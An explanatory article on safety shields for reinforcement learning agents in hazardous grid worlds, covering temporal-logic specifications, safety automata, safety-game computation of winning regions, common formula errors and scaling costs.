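# Logical safety shields for reinforcement learning agents in grid worlds with hazards

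## What a shield does and the ideas it rests on

A shield is a logical component that checks each action of a learning agent before the environment executes it, and blocks or replaces actions that could lead to a hazard. For example, suppose an agent that moves one cell at a time is in column 2, row 2 of a grid. Its goal is two cells to the east, in column 4, and the cell between them contains lava. If the agent proposes "east", the shield blocks the move because it leads into lava, and passes "north" to the environment instead. The agent ends the step unharmed in row 3, slightly further from its goal. If the agent had proposed "north", the shield would have passed that action on unchanged.

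*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield as a function that assigns a set of allowed actions to every state. The action that reaches the environment must belong to this set, and if the agent's own choice already belongs to it, the shield must pass that choice through unaltered. These conditions don't ensure that the sets are correct, or prevent the shield from being too restrictive. For example, a shield that allowed only standing still would meet both conditions. Builders therefore also want a shield to be permissive, which means that it restricts safe behaviour as little as possible.

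### Why a penalty for lava is not enough

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step, it observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, which may involve chance. The agent learns by changing its policy to increase its total reward.

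The environment is usually modelled as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a rule for the rewards. These probabilities don't depend on how the agent reached the current state. In the lava grid, the states are the cells and the actions are the moves north, east, south and west. On a dry floor, every move leads to one particular cell with probability 1. On a slippery floor, "north" might move the agent north with probability 0.9 and east with probability 0.1. The agent tries to maximise the expected value of its return, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁ is the first reward, r₂ is the second, and the discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

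A penalty for touching lava, say −1 against +1 for reaching the goal, can teach the agent to avoid it, but the agent receives the penalty only after stepping in. Q-learning, a common method, estimates the return for every pair of state and action. If all the estimates start at zero, the four moves are tied in the cell beside the lava, and on its first visit the agent steps in with probability 1/4. The estimate for that move then falls, but Q-learning agents usually keep picking a random action some of the time, because otherwise they might never discover a better route. If they do so on 10% of steps, they randomly pick the move into the lava on 2.5% of visits to that cell. Over 100 visits, the chance of doing so at least once is 1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰, or about 92%, whatever the size of the penalty.

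Even after training, an agent may risk a penalty if doing so raises its expected return. Suppose that γ is 0.95, reaching the goal earns 1, and falling into lava incurs a penalty of 1. A short route reaches the goal in five steps, with a 4% chance of slipping into lava on the first. Its expected return is 0.96 × 0.95⁴ − 0.04, or about 0.74. A safe detour of nine steps earns 0.95⁸, or about 0.66, so an agent that maximises its return takes the short route. A penalty of 3 would just reverse the preference, but the designer would need to know the slip probability and the length of both routes to work that out. Simply choosing a huge penalty can also hurt performance. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) found that, in a 9×9 grid, an unshielded agent with large penalties never reached the best reward.

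Pranger and Könighofer (2026) tested almost exactly this set-up in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, with slippery tiles beside lava, a slip probability of 0.1 and rewards of +1 and −1. On average over five runs, the unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training.

Agents that start with some knowledge of lava can also fail by misjudging their position. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a language model that read the grid as text and walked along beneath a row of lava to get around it. The model miscounted the columns, concluded that it had passed the end of the row, and moved up into a lava tile, losing 51 points. A larger penalty would not have corrected the count, but a shield using the agent's true coordinates would have blocked the move.

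### Before the choice or after it

A shield can act at two points in the loop between agent and environment. A pre-shield acts before the agent chooses an action. It receives the current state and gives the agent a list of the allowed actions. In column 2, row 2 of the lava grid, that list is north, south and west. A post-shield acts after the agent has chosen. It receives the state and the chosen action, passes the action on if it is safe, and otherwise replaces it with a fallback action. In the same cell, it passes on north, south or west but replaces east with, for instance, north. Alshiekh and colleagues called these "preemptive" and "post-posed" shielding.

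Pre-shields and post-shields with the same allowed sets keep the agent out of the same cells, but they have different requirements. A pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that can take a list of forbidden actions, called an action mask, as input. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents action masks as one form that a shield can take when the actions are discrete. A post-shield works with any agent, including one whose policy no longer changes. However, someone must choose the fallback action, and an agent that proposes one action but sees the result of another can learn the wrong lesson.

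### Sentences and entailment

To check a move, the shield needs facts about the grid in a form that a computer can reason with. The simplest is propositional logic. Its sentences combine statements that are either true or false, using "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→). For the agent in column 2, row 2, let

- E stand for "the agent moves east",
- N for "its next cell is column 3, row 2",
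- L for "column 3, row 2 holds lava",
- H for "the agent enters lava".

Then (N ∧ L) → H is a propositional sentence meaning that if the next cell is that one and it holds lava, the agent enters lava.

An agent's or shield's knowledge base is the set of sentences it holds about its world. Suppose it contains E → N, (N ∧ L) → H, and L. A knowledge base entails a sentence if the sentence is true in every situation in which the whole knowledge base is true. Of the sixteen ways to assign true or false to the four letters, only four make all three sentences true, and E → H is true in each of them. The knowledge base therefore entails E → H, "if the agent moves east, it enters lava", which is the shield's reason to block the move.

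The three sentences do not entail ¬E → ¬H. In one of the four combinations, the agent goes another way and still enters lava. This combination is possible because none of the sentences rules out lava elsewhere. A strict shield requires proof that a move is safe, and failing to prove that the move is dangerous does not provide it.

### Where shields come from

The idea of a component that only forbids actions comes from control theory. In 1987 Ramadge and Wonham, in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, studied processes that move from state to state through separate events, such as a job arriving or a machine breaking down. A supervisor watches the events and may disable some of them, but it cannot disable others, such as the breakdown. Their later survey, *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, illustrates this with a cat and a mouse in a five-room maze. The supervisor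 can open and close every door except one of the cat's. It must keep the animals from meeting, ensure that both can always return to their starting rooms, and otherwise leave them as free as possible. The computed solution lets either animal move first. If the cat leaves its room first, the supervisor shuts the mouse in and the cat may roam the rest of the maze. If the mouse leaves first, the cat stays locked in, and the mouse may visit only rooms from which it can return.

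*Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (Wonham, Cai and Rudie, 2018), a history of the field, explains that the word "supervisor" marked a contrast with a controller. A supervisor disables events, whereas a controller forces them to happen. Supervisors were also required to be permissive, because disabling every event that can be disabled often satisfies the specification trivially. A pre-shield is very close to such a supervisor, since it can disable the agent's moves but not its slips on the floor. A post-shield goes further because it also imposes an action.

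The word "shield" in this sense comes from hardware. In *Shield Synthesis* (2015), Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues proposed attaching a small circuit to one too complex to verify in full. The small circuit enforces a few critical rules, so engineers need to trust only that circuit. Their example is a traffic light at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. Two of its rules are that both roads must never have green together, and that both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches. If p means "an emergency vehicle approaches", and h and f mean green on the highway and on the farm road, then two propositional formulas make a complete shield for these rules. The shield replaces h with ¬p ∧ h and f with ¬p ∧ ¬h ∧ f. If the controller gives green to both roads when no emergency vehicle is approaching, the highway keeps its green and the farm road gets red. If the controller's output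 already satisfies both rules, the shield leaves it unchanged. A third rule, that both roads must have red for a moment before green passes from one to the other, requires memory of the previous step. Such rules call for a logic with operators for time, such as linear temporal logic (LTL).

Bloem and colleagues required a shield to guarantee correctness, meaning that the system and shield together obey the rules, and minimum interference, meaning that the shield changes the system's output only when it must and as little as possible. Earlier enforcement methods could halt a program that was about to break a rule, or delay its actions until they were shown to be safe. A circuit must produce an output at every clock tick, so its shield can do neither.

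Alshiekh and colleagues applied the idea to learning agents in their 2017 preprint. The traffic rules restrict the controller's outputs directly, but a rule about lava concerns where an output leads, so the shield also needs a model of the environment. It must also plan ahead, because a car heading for a cliff, in their example, has to brake long before it reaches the edge. The preprint describes both pre-shields and post-shields, while the version published in 2018 keeps only the post-shield. Accounts of who came first differ slightly. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) credit the first shields for reinforcement learning to a 2017 article on shield synthesis, and note that Fulton and Platzer independently developed a related method using a theorem prover for the checking.

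### Penalties, cost constraints and shields

A constrained MDP is a middle course between the penalty and the shield. It separates safety from the reward by giving each step a cost as well as a reward, and the agent maximises its expected return while keeping its expected total cost at or below a limit d. If entering lava costs 1 and ends the run, and d is 0.05, then a policy that ends in lava in one run out of twenty is acceptable. This improves on the penalty because the designer states a tolerable rate of accidents instead of guessing how heavily to weigh lava against goals.

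However, the condition applies to an average over runs, and a learner that starts without a model has to estimate that average from its own accidents. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) concludes that constrained methods give no safety guarantee during learning. It concludes much the same about methods that turn a logical formula into a reward, which minimise the risk of violations after training but need some further restriction on exploration to be safe during it. The survey also describes how Simão and colleagues addressed this problem for a constrained learner. They gave it a smaller MDP covering only the safety-relevant part of the environment and used this to limit exploration, so that the agent could learn without breaking its constraints.

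An agent cannot learn from accidents how to avoid its first one, so any method that prevents the first accident must use outside knowledge, as Alshiekh and colleagues point out. A shield gets this knowledge from an explicit model, and its guarantee holds only as far as the model is correct. If the model leaves out a lava cell, the shield will let the agent walk into it. A designer can combine a shield with other methods, and shielded agents often receive penalties too.

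### Why grid worlds

Most of this work uses small grids, because their states can be listed and their hazards are labelled. The environments in one well-known suite are 10×10 grids with four moves, according to *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022). That makes at most 100 positions for the agent and 400 pairs of position and move, few enough to check one by one. A second moving figure raises the number of joint positions to 10,000, which a computer can still handle easily. Alshiekh and colleagues needed 0.6 seconds to compute a shield for a 15×9 grid with a moving opponent. In a grid, "lava" is a label on a cell. In a camera image, a vision system must first recognise the hazard, and Könighofer and colleagues (2025) note that a shield cannot ensure that such a system classifies an object correctly.

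*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), the paper that introduced the suite, defends such simple tests by arguing that an algorithm that misbehaves in them is unlikely to be safe in the real world, where testing is much harder. This does not imply that an algorithm that behaves well in them is safe, and that inference is especially doubtful for shields. Alshiekh and colleagues gave their grid-world shields a precise model of the grid. Pranger and Könighofer's software generates the shield's model automatically from the grid, so the two agree by construction. Because the model cannot be wrong in these tests, they leave out the weakness that matters most elsewhere, and good results are weak evidence about a shield whose builder had to estimate the model.

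## Writing the hazard as a logical formula

A shield enforces the formula its builder wrote, which may differ from the rule the builder intended. Even a perfect model of the grid does not correct this mismatch. The builder therefore has to choose a logic that can express the hazard, and then check that the formula matches the intended rule.

### From a single action to a whole run

The simplest rules restrict one action at one moment. Let A stand for "the cell to the east holds lava" and E for "the agent moves east". The propositional sentence A → ¬E means "if lava lies east, do not move east", and three similar sentences cover the other directions. A shield can check all four from the contents of the neighbouring cells.

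These rules work only if each move takes the agent in the direction it names. On a slippery floor, "north" may carry the agent east into the lava, and a rule against choosing "east" does not prevent that. A safer rule describes the hazard itself, "the agent is never in lava", and the shield computes which actions could violate it. Because "never" refers to every moment of a run, this rule needs linear temporal logic (LTL).

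An LTL formula is true or false of a trace, which is a sequence of positions 0, 1, 2 and so on, each listing the statements that are true at that moment. In a grid, the lists come from labels on the states: whenever the agent is in a lava cell, the list contains "lava". The formula has no other access to the grid, so a wrong label defeats a correct formula. LTL has four main operators:

| Formula | Reading | True at position i if |
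|---|---|---|
| X p | next p | p is true at position i + 1 |
| G p | always p | p is true at i and at every later position |
| F p | eventually p | p is true at i or at some later position |
| p U q | p until q | q is true at i or at some later position, and p is true at every position from i until then |

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at position 0. "Never in lava" becomes G ¬lava. Such a formula is an invariant, which means it applies the same test to every state, regardless of what came before. According to the 2022 survey by Könighofer and colleagues, most work on enforcing safety for learning agents uses LTL, and several of the papers consider only invariants.

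### Rules with memory

Other rules depend on the agent's history. In the 9×9 grid of Alshiekh and colleagues, the robot must not stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. If b means "the agent is on a bomb", the rule is

G ¬(b ∧ Xb ∧ XXb).

The formula means that the agent is never on a bomb for three time steps in a row. A rule about standing beside a bomb would use the same formula with a different meaning for b.

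Suppose the agent is on a bomb at positions 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6 of a trace, but not at 0 or 3. To evaluate the formula, take the part after G at each position in turn:

| Position | On a bomb? | ¬(b ∧ Xb ∧ XXb) | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | true | b is false |
| 1 | yes | true | the agent is off the bomb at position 3 |
| 2 | yes | true | the agent is off the bomb at position 3 |
| 3 | no | true | b is false |
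| 4 | yes | false | the agent is on a bomb at 4, 5 and 6 |

G requires "true" in every row, so the trace violates the rule, and nothing after position 6 can change that. The formula fails at position 4 because X makes its value depend on later positions, but the agent does not do the forbidden thing until position 6 and could still have stepped off before then.

"Do not enter the red room before picking up the key" also needs memory. Let r mean "the agent is in the red room" and k "the agent picks up the key". The correct formula is (¬r U k) ∨ G ¬r, which logicians shorten to ¬r W k, where W stands for "weak until". The formula ¬r U k alone is too strict because U requires the agent to pick up the key at some point. An agent that never picks up the key would violate it, even if it never enters the red room.

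The rule is simpler if the state of the grid already records whether the agent is carrying the key. If c stands for "the agent carries the key" and the agent cannot drop it, the rule is G(r → c). This is an invariant, because r → c can be checked in each state without looking at the history.

### Safety and liveness

Shields are built for safety properties. A property is a safety property if every trace that violates it has a bad prefix, meaning a finite opening part after which no continuation can satisfy the property. In the bomb example, positions 0 to 6 form a bad prefix. A liveness property is the opposite case: whatever has happened so far, some continuation still satisfies it. The following five requirements show the difference:

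| Requirement | Formula | Kind | What completes a bad prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never enter lava | G ¬lava | safety | one step into lava |
| Never stay on a bomb for more than two steps | G ¬(b ∧ Xb ∧ XXb) | safety | a third consecutive step on a bomb |
| Do not enter the red room before picking up the key | ¬r W k | safety | entering the red room without having picked up the key |
| Reach the goal within 30 steps | F≤30 goal | safety | the thirtieth step without reaching the goal |
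| Eventually reach the goal | F goal | liveness | nothing |

The deadline is a safety property, even though reaching a goal is something good, because the failure is final once 30 steps have passed without success. F≤30 goal is short for "goal ∨ X goal ∨ XX goal ∨ …", up to thirty X's. A shield can enforce this formula, but it may end up steering the agent. With five steps left and the goal five cells away, it would have to block every move that does not bring the agent closer.

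A shield that only prevents bad prefixes would never intervene to enforce "eventually reach the goal", because an agent that has wandered for a million steps may still arrive on the next one. The formula ¬r U k combines the safety property ¬r W k with the liveness property F k, and such a shield can enforce only the safety part.

Alechina and Logan, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields*, give a quick test based on the form of the formula. A formula expresses a safety property if its only temporal operators are X and G once every "not" has been moved inwards to apply only to single statements. The bomb rule passes, because it becomes G(¬b ∨ X¬b ∨ XX¬b). A formula can fail the test and still express a safety property, although the lecture treats the test as equivalent to the definition by bad prefixes. The key rule, for example, contains U when written out in full, yet every violation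 of it has a bad prefix.

### An automaton for the bomb rule

A shield cannot store an ever-growing history and re-evaluate the formula at each step. Instead, software translates the formula into a safety automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the labels one position at a time. For the bomb rule, the automaton only has to count consecutive steps on a bomb:

| Current state | Agent is not on a bomb | Agent is on a bomb |
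|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | violated |
| violated | violated | violated |

On the trace evaluated above, the automaton passes through 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2 and "violated".

Papers use opposite conventions for marking the states of these automata. Alshiekh and colleagues mark the states that a run may visit, here 0, 1 and 2. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026), a method for shielding agents whose environment may be unknown, uses automata that accept bad prefixes, so reaching the "accepting" state means a violation has occurred. Anyone moving an automaton between tools has to check which convention applies.

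The next step is to pair the automaton with the grid. Each state of the combined model, called the product, consists of a cell and a count. When the agent moves, the grid determines the new cell, and that cell's label determines the new count. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) stresses that the automaton must read the label of the state the agent enters, not the one it leaves. Otherwise, the count would lag by a step, and the shield would detect the third step on the bomb too late.

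Suppose the agent has a fifth action, "stay", and is standing on a bomb in column 5, row 5. If the count is 1, staying raises it to 2, which the rule allows. If the count is already 2, staying leads to "violated". Whether "stay" is allowed therefore depends on the pair, not just the cell. If we call every pair that contains "violated" unsafe, the bomb rule becomes the invariant G ¬unsafe on pairs. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that, under any given policy, the probability of satisfying the original rule is 1 minus the probability of ever reaching an unsafe pair. The shield then only has to avoid a set of unsafe pairs, whatever the original rule was.

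Pairing each cell with an automaton state makes the model larger. A 9×9 grid has 81 cells, so four automaton states give 324 pairs, though many of them never occur. If four cells hold bombs and there are no walls, the 77 other cells always have count 0 and the bomb cells have count 1 or 2, which leaves 85 pairs that the agent can visit without breaking the rule. However, Alechina and Logan note that in the worst case the automaton's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

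The rules that Goodall and Belardinelli used were far from that worst case. Avoiding lava needed 2 automaton states. In the video game *Seaquest*, the rule that a submarine must surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver needed 31. A grid-world rule with a 10-step deadline and a short stay at the destination needed 22. In their 15×15 grid, this last rule raises the number of states from 225 to 4,950. Long deadlines add states because the automaton has to track how much time has passed.

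### Asking for a probability

On a slippery floor, the agent may be unable to satisfy G ¬lava with certainty. The builder can then ask how likely a violation is. Programs called model checkers answer such questions about a Markov decision process, and a common language for the questions is probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). Pranger and Könighofer give this example:

`Pmin=? [ F<=15 "unsafe" ]`

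The query `Pmin=? [ F<=15 "unsafe" ]` computes the lowest probability, over all policies the agent could follow, of reaching a state labelled "unsafe" within 15 steps. `P` stands for probability, and `=?` means the result is a number instead of a yes or no. `F` is the "eventually" operator of LTL, here with a limit of 15 steps. Without the limit, as in `Pmin=? [ F "AgentLava" ]`, the query covers the whole future.

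The query uses "min" because the shield's decisions depend on how safe the agent can still be. Pmax would give the probability for an agent trying to reach the hazard. On a dry floor where lava is within walking distance of every cell, that probability is 1 everywhere without a step limit, so it doesn't help distinguish good moves from bad ones. The builder sets the highest acceptable probability separately from the query, and in this example it is 0.05.

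PCTL allows only one temporal operator at a time inside the square brackets, applied to descriptions of states. The bomb rule therefore cannot be written directly in PCTL, but in the product it becomes a question about reaching an "unsafe" state.

If other figures move through the grid with goals of their own, the model is a game, and the query language is an extension called rPATL. Pranger and Könighofer's query for an agent with a pursuer is

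`«agent» Pmin=? [ F "AgentCaught" ]`

The double brackets name the players whose actions the shield controls. All other players are assumed to maximize the agent's probability of being caught. The result is the lowest such probability that the agent can guarantee, however the pursuer behaves.

### Errors in the formula, and tests that expose them

People often get LTL formulas wrong. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues began the study in *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) after a speaker on robot planning made a mistake while introducing LTL and nobody in the partly expert audience objected. They asked people to translate English sentences into LTL, as a shield's builder needs to do, and 47% of the students' answers were wrong, as were 28% of those from researchers who had used LTL before. Error rates for translating formulas into English were lower, at about 23% for students and 15% for researchers.

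The most common mistake was leaving out "always". *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) reports the same result for a later online tutor. The tutor shows learners a trace that satisfies either the right formula or the wrong one, but not both. A builder can test a specification in a similar way by writing down a few short runs, deciding by hand which ones the rule should allow, and checking whether the formula allows the same ones.

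| Mistake | Intended | Written | Run that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing "always" | G ¬lava | ¬lava | Start on dry floor, then enter lava: wrongly allowed |
| "Until" for "weak until" | ¬r W k | ¬r U k | Never touch the key or enter the red room: wrongly forbidden |
| "Always" inside "until" | ¬r W k | (G ¬r) U k | Walk to the key, pick it up, then enter the red room: wrongly forbidden |
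| Wrong number of steps | G ¬(b ∧ Xb ∧ XXb) | G ¬(b ∧ Xb) | Spend exactly two steps on a bomb: wrongly forbidden |

The examples include runs that the rule should allow, because a formula can also be too strict. Under (G ¬r) U k, an agent that starts without the key is never allowed to enter the red room, even after it picks up the key.

A miswritten formula can forbid nothing. Goodall and Belardinelli describe a rule for their grids under which an agent that reaches a cell of type B must remain there for one more step. The printed formula is (¬B ∧ XB) → XB, which is true of every trace because the conclusion repeats part of the condition. The rule as described is G((¬B ∧ XB) → XXB). A run that enters B and leaves at once breaks this rule but satisfies the printed formula. The automaton they report for the rule has four states, whereas a rule that forbids nothing needs only one, so the mistake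 is probably confined to the printed formula.

The rule with the 10-step deadline has a similar problem. After reaching B, the agent must reach a cell of type M within 10 steps and stay there, but the printed formula is B → F≤10(M → XM). Since M → XM is true whenever the agent is not on M, an agent standing on B satisfies the formula immediately. The second arrow should be an "and", giving B → F≤10(M ∧ XM). Testing the printed formula on a run that visits B but never reaches M exposes the error, because the formula accepts that run. Software can also search for such errors by checking whether any trace violates the formula.

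Finite episodes cause another problem. Standard LTL assumes infinite traces, but training episodes are finite, and in the version for finite traces that Bacchiani uses, every formula beginning with X is false at the last position. The two forms of the bomb rule are then not equivalent. If an episode ends just as the agent steps onto a bomb for the first time, G ¬(b ∧ Xb ∧ XXb) allows this, but G(¬b ∨ X¬b ∨ XX¬b) does not, because all three alternatives are false at the last position. Checking a formula against a run that ends after one step on the hazard reveals this difference. Experts make mistakes here too. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues asked participants at a symposium on finite-trace logics which equations remain valid when traces are finite, and 21% of the answers were wrong.

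A run can also satisfy a formula without testing it. Bacchiani gives an example on a grid with holes, where the formula G(act → F reset) requires an agent that visits a cell labelled "act" to visit one labelled "reset" later. Two paths reach the goal in eight moves and satisfy the specification, but one visits both cells and the other avoids "act". To tell them apart, Bacchiani replaces "reset" with "false", as though resetting were impossible, and evaluates the formula again. The path that avoids "act" still passes, so the reset requirement played no part in its success. Similarly, a hundred successful runs in which the agent never steps on a bomb would be no evidence that the builder wrote the bomb rule correctly.

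## Working out which actions are safe by looking ahead

Once the rule has become a set of unsafe states, the shield must determine which actions keep the agent out of them. The simplest method is a one-step check, which blocks an action only if it leads directly to an unsafe state. In some grids, however, every path from an otherwise harmless cell ends in lava. A one-step check lets the agent enter such a cell and detects the danger only when no safe action is left.

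### A row of five cells

Suppose cells A to E lie in a row from west to east, and E holds lava. C and D are conveyor belts, where the only action is "east". In A and B, the agent can choose "east" or "stay".

If an agent in B proposes "east", the one-step check allows it because C has no lava. From C, the belt carries the agent to D, which also has no lava. In D, the check blocks "east" because it leads into lava, but the agent has no other action. The shield could have saved the agent only by blocking "east" in B.

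To find such traps, the shield's software works backwards from the lava. In each round, it marks every cell in which all available actions lead to cells marked in earlier rounds:

| Round | Newly marked | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| start | E | it holds lava |
| 1 | D | its only action leads to E |
| 2 | C | its only action leads to D |
| 3 | none | the agent can stay in A or B |

Round 3 marks nothing, so further rounds would not either, and the computation stops. E is unsafe, and C and D are dangerous. A and B form the winning region, the set of states from which the agent can avoid the lava forever. The shield allows an action only if it leads to a cell in this region. It allows both actions in A, but in B it allows "stay" and blocks "east", although the lava is still three moves away.

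Enforcement methods for ordinary software usually intervene only when the observed trace is about to break the rule. Könighofer and colleagues warn in their 2022 survey that this may be too late for a learning agent. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a water tank that must stay below 100 litres. Once the valve opens, it has to stay open for at least three seconds, and up to 2 litres may flow in each second. Their shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could take it from 94 litres to 100.

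### Playing against the environment

In the row of cells, each action had only one outcome. On a slippery floor, or in a grid with other moving figures, an action can have several. A shield that must never fail has to account for the worst of them, so its builder models the problem as a safety game, with the environment as the agent's opponent. The agent chooses an action, and the environment then chooses one of the possible outcomes. The environment wins if the agent ever enters an unsafe state, and the agent wins otherwise.

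The general algorithm is:

1. Mark every unsafe state.
2. Mark every state in which each available action has at least one marked outcome.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round marks nothing new.
4. The unmarked states form the winning region W. In each of them, allow exactly those actions whose outcomes all lie in W.

The final set of marked states is a fixpoint, so applying step 2 again leaves it unchanged. The algorithm always reaches one because there are finitely many states and every round except the last marks at least one new state. In game theory, this set is called the environment's "attractor" to the unsafe states.

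Suppose B is slippery, so an agent that chooses "stay" there may slide onto C. Both actions in B now have a marked outcome, so round 3 marks B. The winning region shrinks to A, where the shield now blocks "east". The shield blocks it whether the agent slips once in ten attempts or once in a million, because the game contains no probabilities. If the agent could also slide from A to B, the winning region would be empty and no shield could guarantee safety.

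Könighofer and colleagues (2025) apply the algorithm to a delivery drone in a south-west wind. In one cell beside a building, the drone can fly north or east, but the wind may push it north-east instead. The building occupies the cells to the east and north-east, so either choice could end in a crash. The algorithm therefore marks this cell in round 1. In the next two rounds, it marks cells from which the wind can force a crash in two or three steps.

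When other figures move through the grid, each state records all their positions, and the environment's choice includes their moves. Pranger and Könighofer's software treats even a figure on a fixed patrol route as an opponent, so the shield may block moves that would be dangerous only if the figure left its route.

### Why the shield is safe and as permissive as possible

The safety proof uses two facts about the winning region W. First, W contains no unsafe states, because the algorithm marked all of them at the start. Second, every state in W has at least one action whose outcomes all lie in W. If every action in a state had a marked outcome, the algorithm would have marked that state instead of stopping. *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022) calls such a set "closed", meaning that the opponent has no move that leaves it and the other player always has a move that stays inside.

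An agent that starts in W therefore has at least one allowed action, and every allowed action leads to a state in W. The same argument applies in that state, so the agent never runs out of allowed actions and never reaches an unsafe state. The proof assumes that the agent starts in W and that the model includes every outcome that can occur. In the game that Alshiekh and colleagues use, the agent wins automatically if the environment does something the model rules out, so their proof does not guarantee safety in such a run.

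The shield is as permissive as possible. Suppose it blocks an action in some state of W. That action has an outcome t that the algorithm marked in some round i. If i is 0, t is already unsafe. Otherwise, every action in t has an outcome marked in an earlier round, and the environment can choose that outcome. By repeating this, the environment can bring the agent from t to an unsafe state within i steps, whatever the agent does. A shield that allowed the original action could not prevent this, so every correct shield for the same game must block it too.

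There is therefore only one most permissive shield. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) describes it as the union of all shields, because it allows every action that at least one correct shield allows. This shield needs no memory beyond the current state, as long as the state includes any counter the rule requires.

The shield is "as permissive as possible" only relative to the model. For any action that their shield blocks, Alshiekh and colleagues construct an environment that fits the model and in which the action leads to a violation with positive probability. The action may be harmless in the real environment, but the shield has no information that rules out the harmful environment.

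*Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints* (2015) notes that every safety formula has a most permissive strategy. Liveness formulas may not have one. Suppose the agent starts in A and must eventually reach B. A shield could let the agent stay once, ten times or a thousand times before forcing it east. All of these shields are correct, and a higher limit makes a shield more permissive. But a shield with no limit would let the agent stay in A for ever, so there is no most permissive correct shield.

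### How long the computation takes

The running time grows in proportion to the number of transitions in the game graph. Each transition links a state and an action to one possible outcome. A program that rescanned the whole grid in every round would be slower, and might need about 1,000 scans for a belt of 1,000 cells.

*Linear Time Algorithm for Weak Parity Games* (2008) avoids the rescanning by using counters. In a shield computation, each state's counter holds the number of its actions with no marked outcome so far. Whenever the algorithm marks a state, it looks up the transitions that lead into it. If one of them gives an action its first marked outcome, the algorithm subtracts 1 from the counter of the state where that action starts, and marks that state when the counter reaches 0. The algorithm examines each transition at most once, and only if it leads into a marked state. In the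 original row of cells, it examines three of the six moves from A to D.

*Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (Anand, Nayak and Schmuck, 2023) gives this running time as linear in the number of edges of the graph, while *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) gives it as linear in the number of states. For a single agent in a grid, the two bounds differ only by a constant factor, because each state has a limited number of transitions. For example, if the agent has four moves and each has at most three outcomes, there are at most twelve transitions per state.

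### When a one-step check is enough

If every safe state has at least one action whose outcomes are all safe, the first round marks nothing. The winning region then contains every safe state, and a one-step check gives the same shield as the full computation.

Fixed hazards, reliable moves and a "stay" action in every safe cell are enough to ensure this, provided that the rule concerns only the agent's current cell. The agent can then wait for ever wherever it is safe, so no safe cell can be a trap. Each condition matters:

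- If a hazard moves, waiting may not help. An agent in a dead-end corridor with a pursuer at the entrance can stay where it is and still be caught.
- If moves can slip, the check has to cover every cell the agent might slide into, and not just the one it is aiming for. It is then still sufficient as long as "stay" itself never slips.
- Without "stay", the agent needs another safe move. On an ordinary floor it can step back to the cell it came from, but on a conveyor belt it cannot.

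Rules with memory can create traps even on a dry floor, because "stay" may change the counter. The bomb rule, for example, allows at most two consecutive steps on a bomb. If nine bomb cells form a 3×3 square, an agent that walks straight to the centre arrives on its second consecutive step on a bomb. All four neighbouring cells also hold bombs, so every action, including "stay", leads to a forbidden third step. A one-step check lets the agent into the centre. The full shield blocks the move, because the first round of the backward computation marks the combination of the centre cell and a count of 2 as unsafe.

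### The cost of many moving figures

The amount of computation grows linearly with the size of the game graph, but the graph grows exponentially with the number of moving figures. In a 10×10 grid, the agent and three other moving figures have 100⁴, or 100 million, joint positions. If each of the four figures has four moves, there are 4⁴ = 256 transitions from each joint position, or about 25.6 billion in total. Adding another figure would multiply the number of positions by 100 and the number of transitions by 400.

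Brorholt and colleagues encountered this growth with a line of three cars, in which agents controlled the two at the back. The distance between neighbouring cars had to stay above 0 and below 200 metres. They tried to compute a single shield for both agents but stopped after 12 hours, when the computation was less than 3% complete. When they lowered the maximum distance to 50 metres, which made the state space much smaller, the computation took 78 minutes.

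Reported limits on the number of states vary with the method. Könighofer and colleagues (2025) write that the best shielding methods can handle environments with billions of states. Pranger and Könighofer say that their tool, which represents every state individually, is suitable only for small state spaces.

### Leaving out features that do not affect safety

One way to shrink the game is to leave out everything that has no bearing on the hazard. Suppose a 10×10 grid contains lava and ten coins. A full state description records which coins the agent has collected, which gives 100 × 2¹⁰ = 102,400 states. If the coins affect neither the lava nor the agent's moves, the shield can ignore them and work with 100 states while still allowing exactly the same moves. For the delivery drone, Könighofer and colleagues (2025) suggest leaving out the temperature and the position of the destination.

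The shield then needs a function that translates each observation into a state of the smaller model. In Pranger and Könighofer's general software, the user writes this function. A mistake in it could make the shield look up the wrong cell, even if the model and the game's solution are correct.

Leaving out a feature that affects safety can make the shield less permissive or unsafe. Suppose a switch elsewhere in the grid turns the conveyor belts on and off, and the agent can stay on a belt while it is off. A model without the switch has to allow for both settings, so an agent that chooses "stay" in C might remain there or be carried to D. The shield therefore blocks "east" in B even when the belts are off, which is safe but less permissive. If the builder assumed that the belts were always off, the shield would let the agent be carried into the lava. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore require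 the smaller model to be conservative, meaning it must allow everything that can happen in the real environment.

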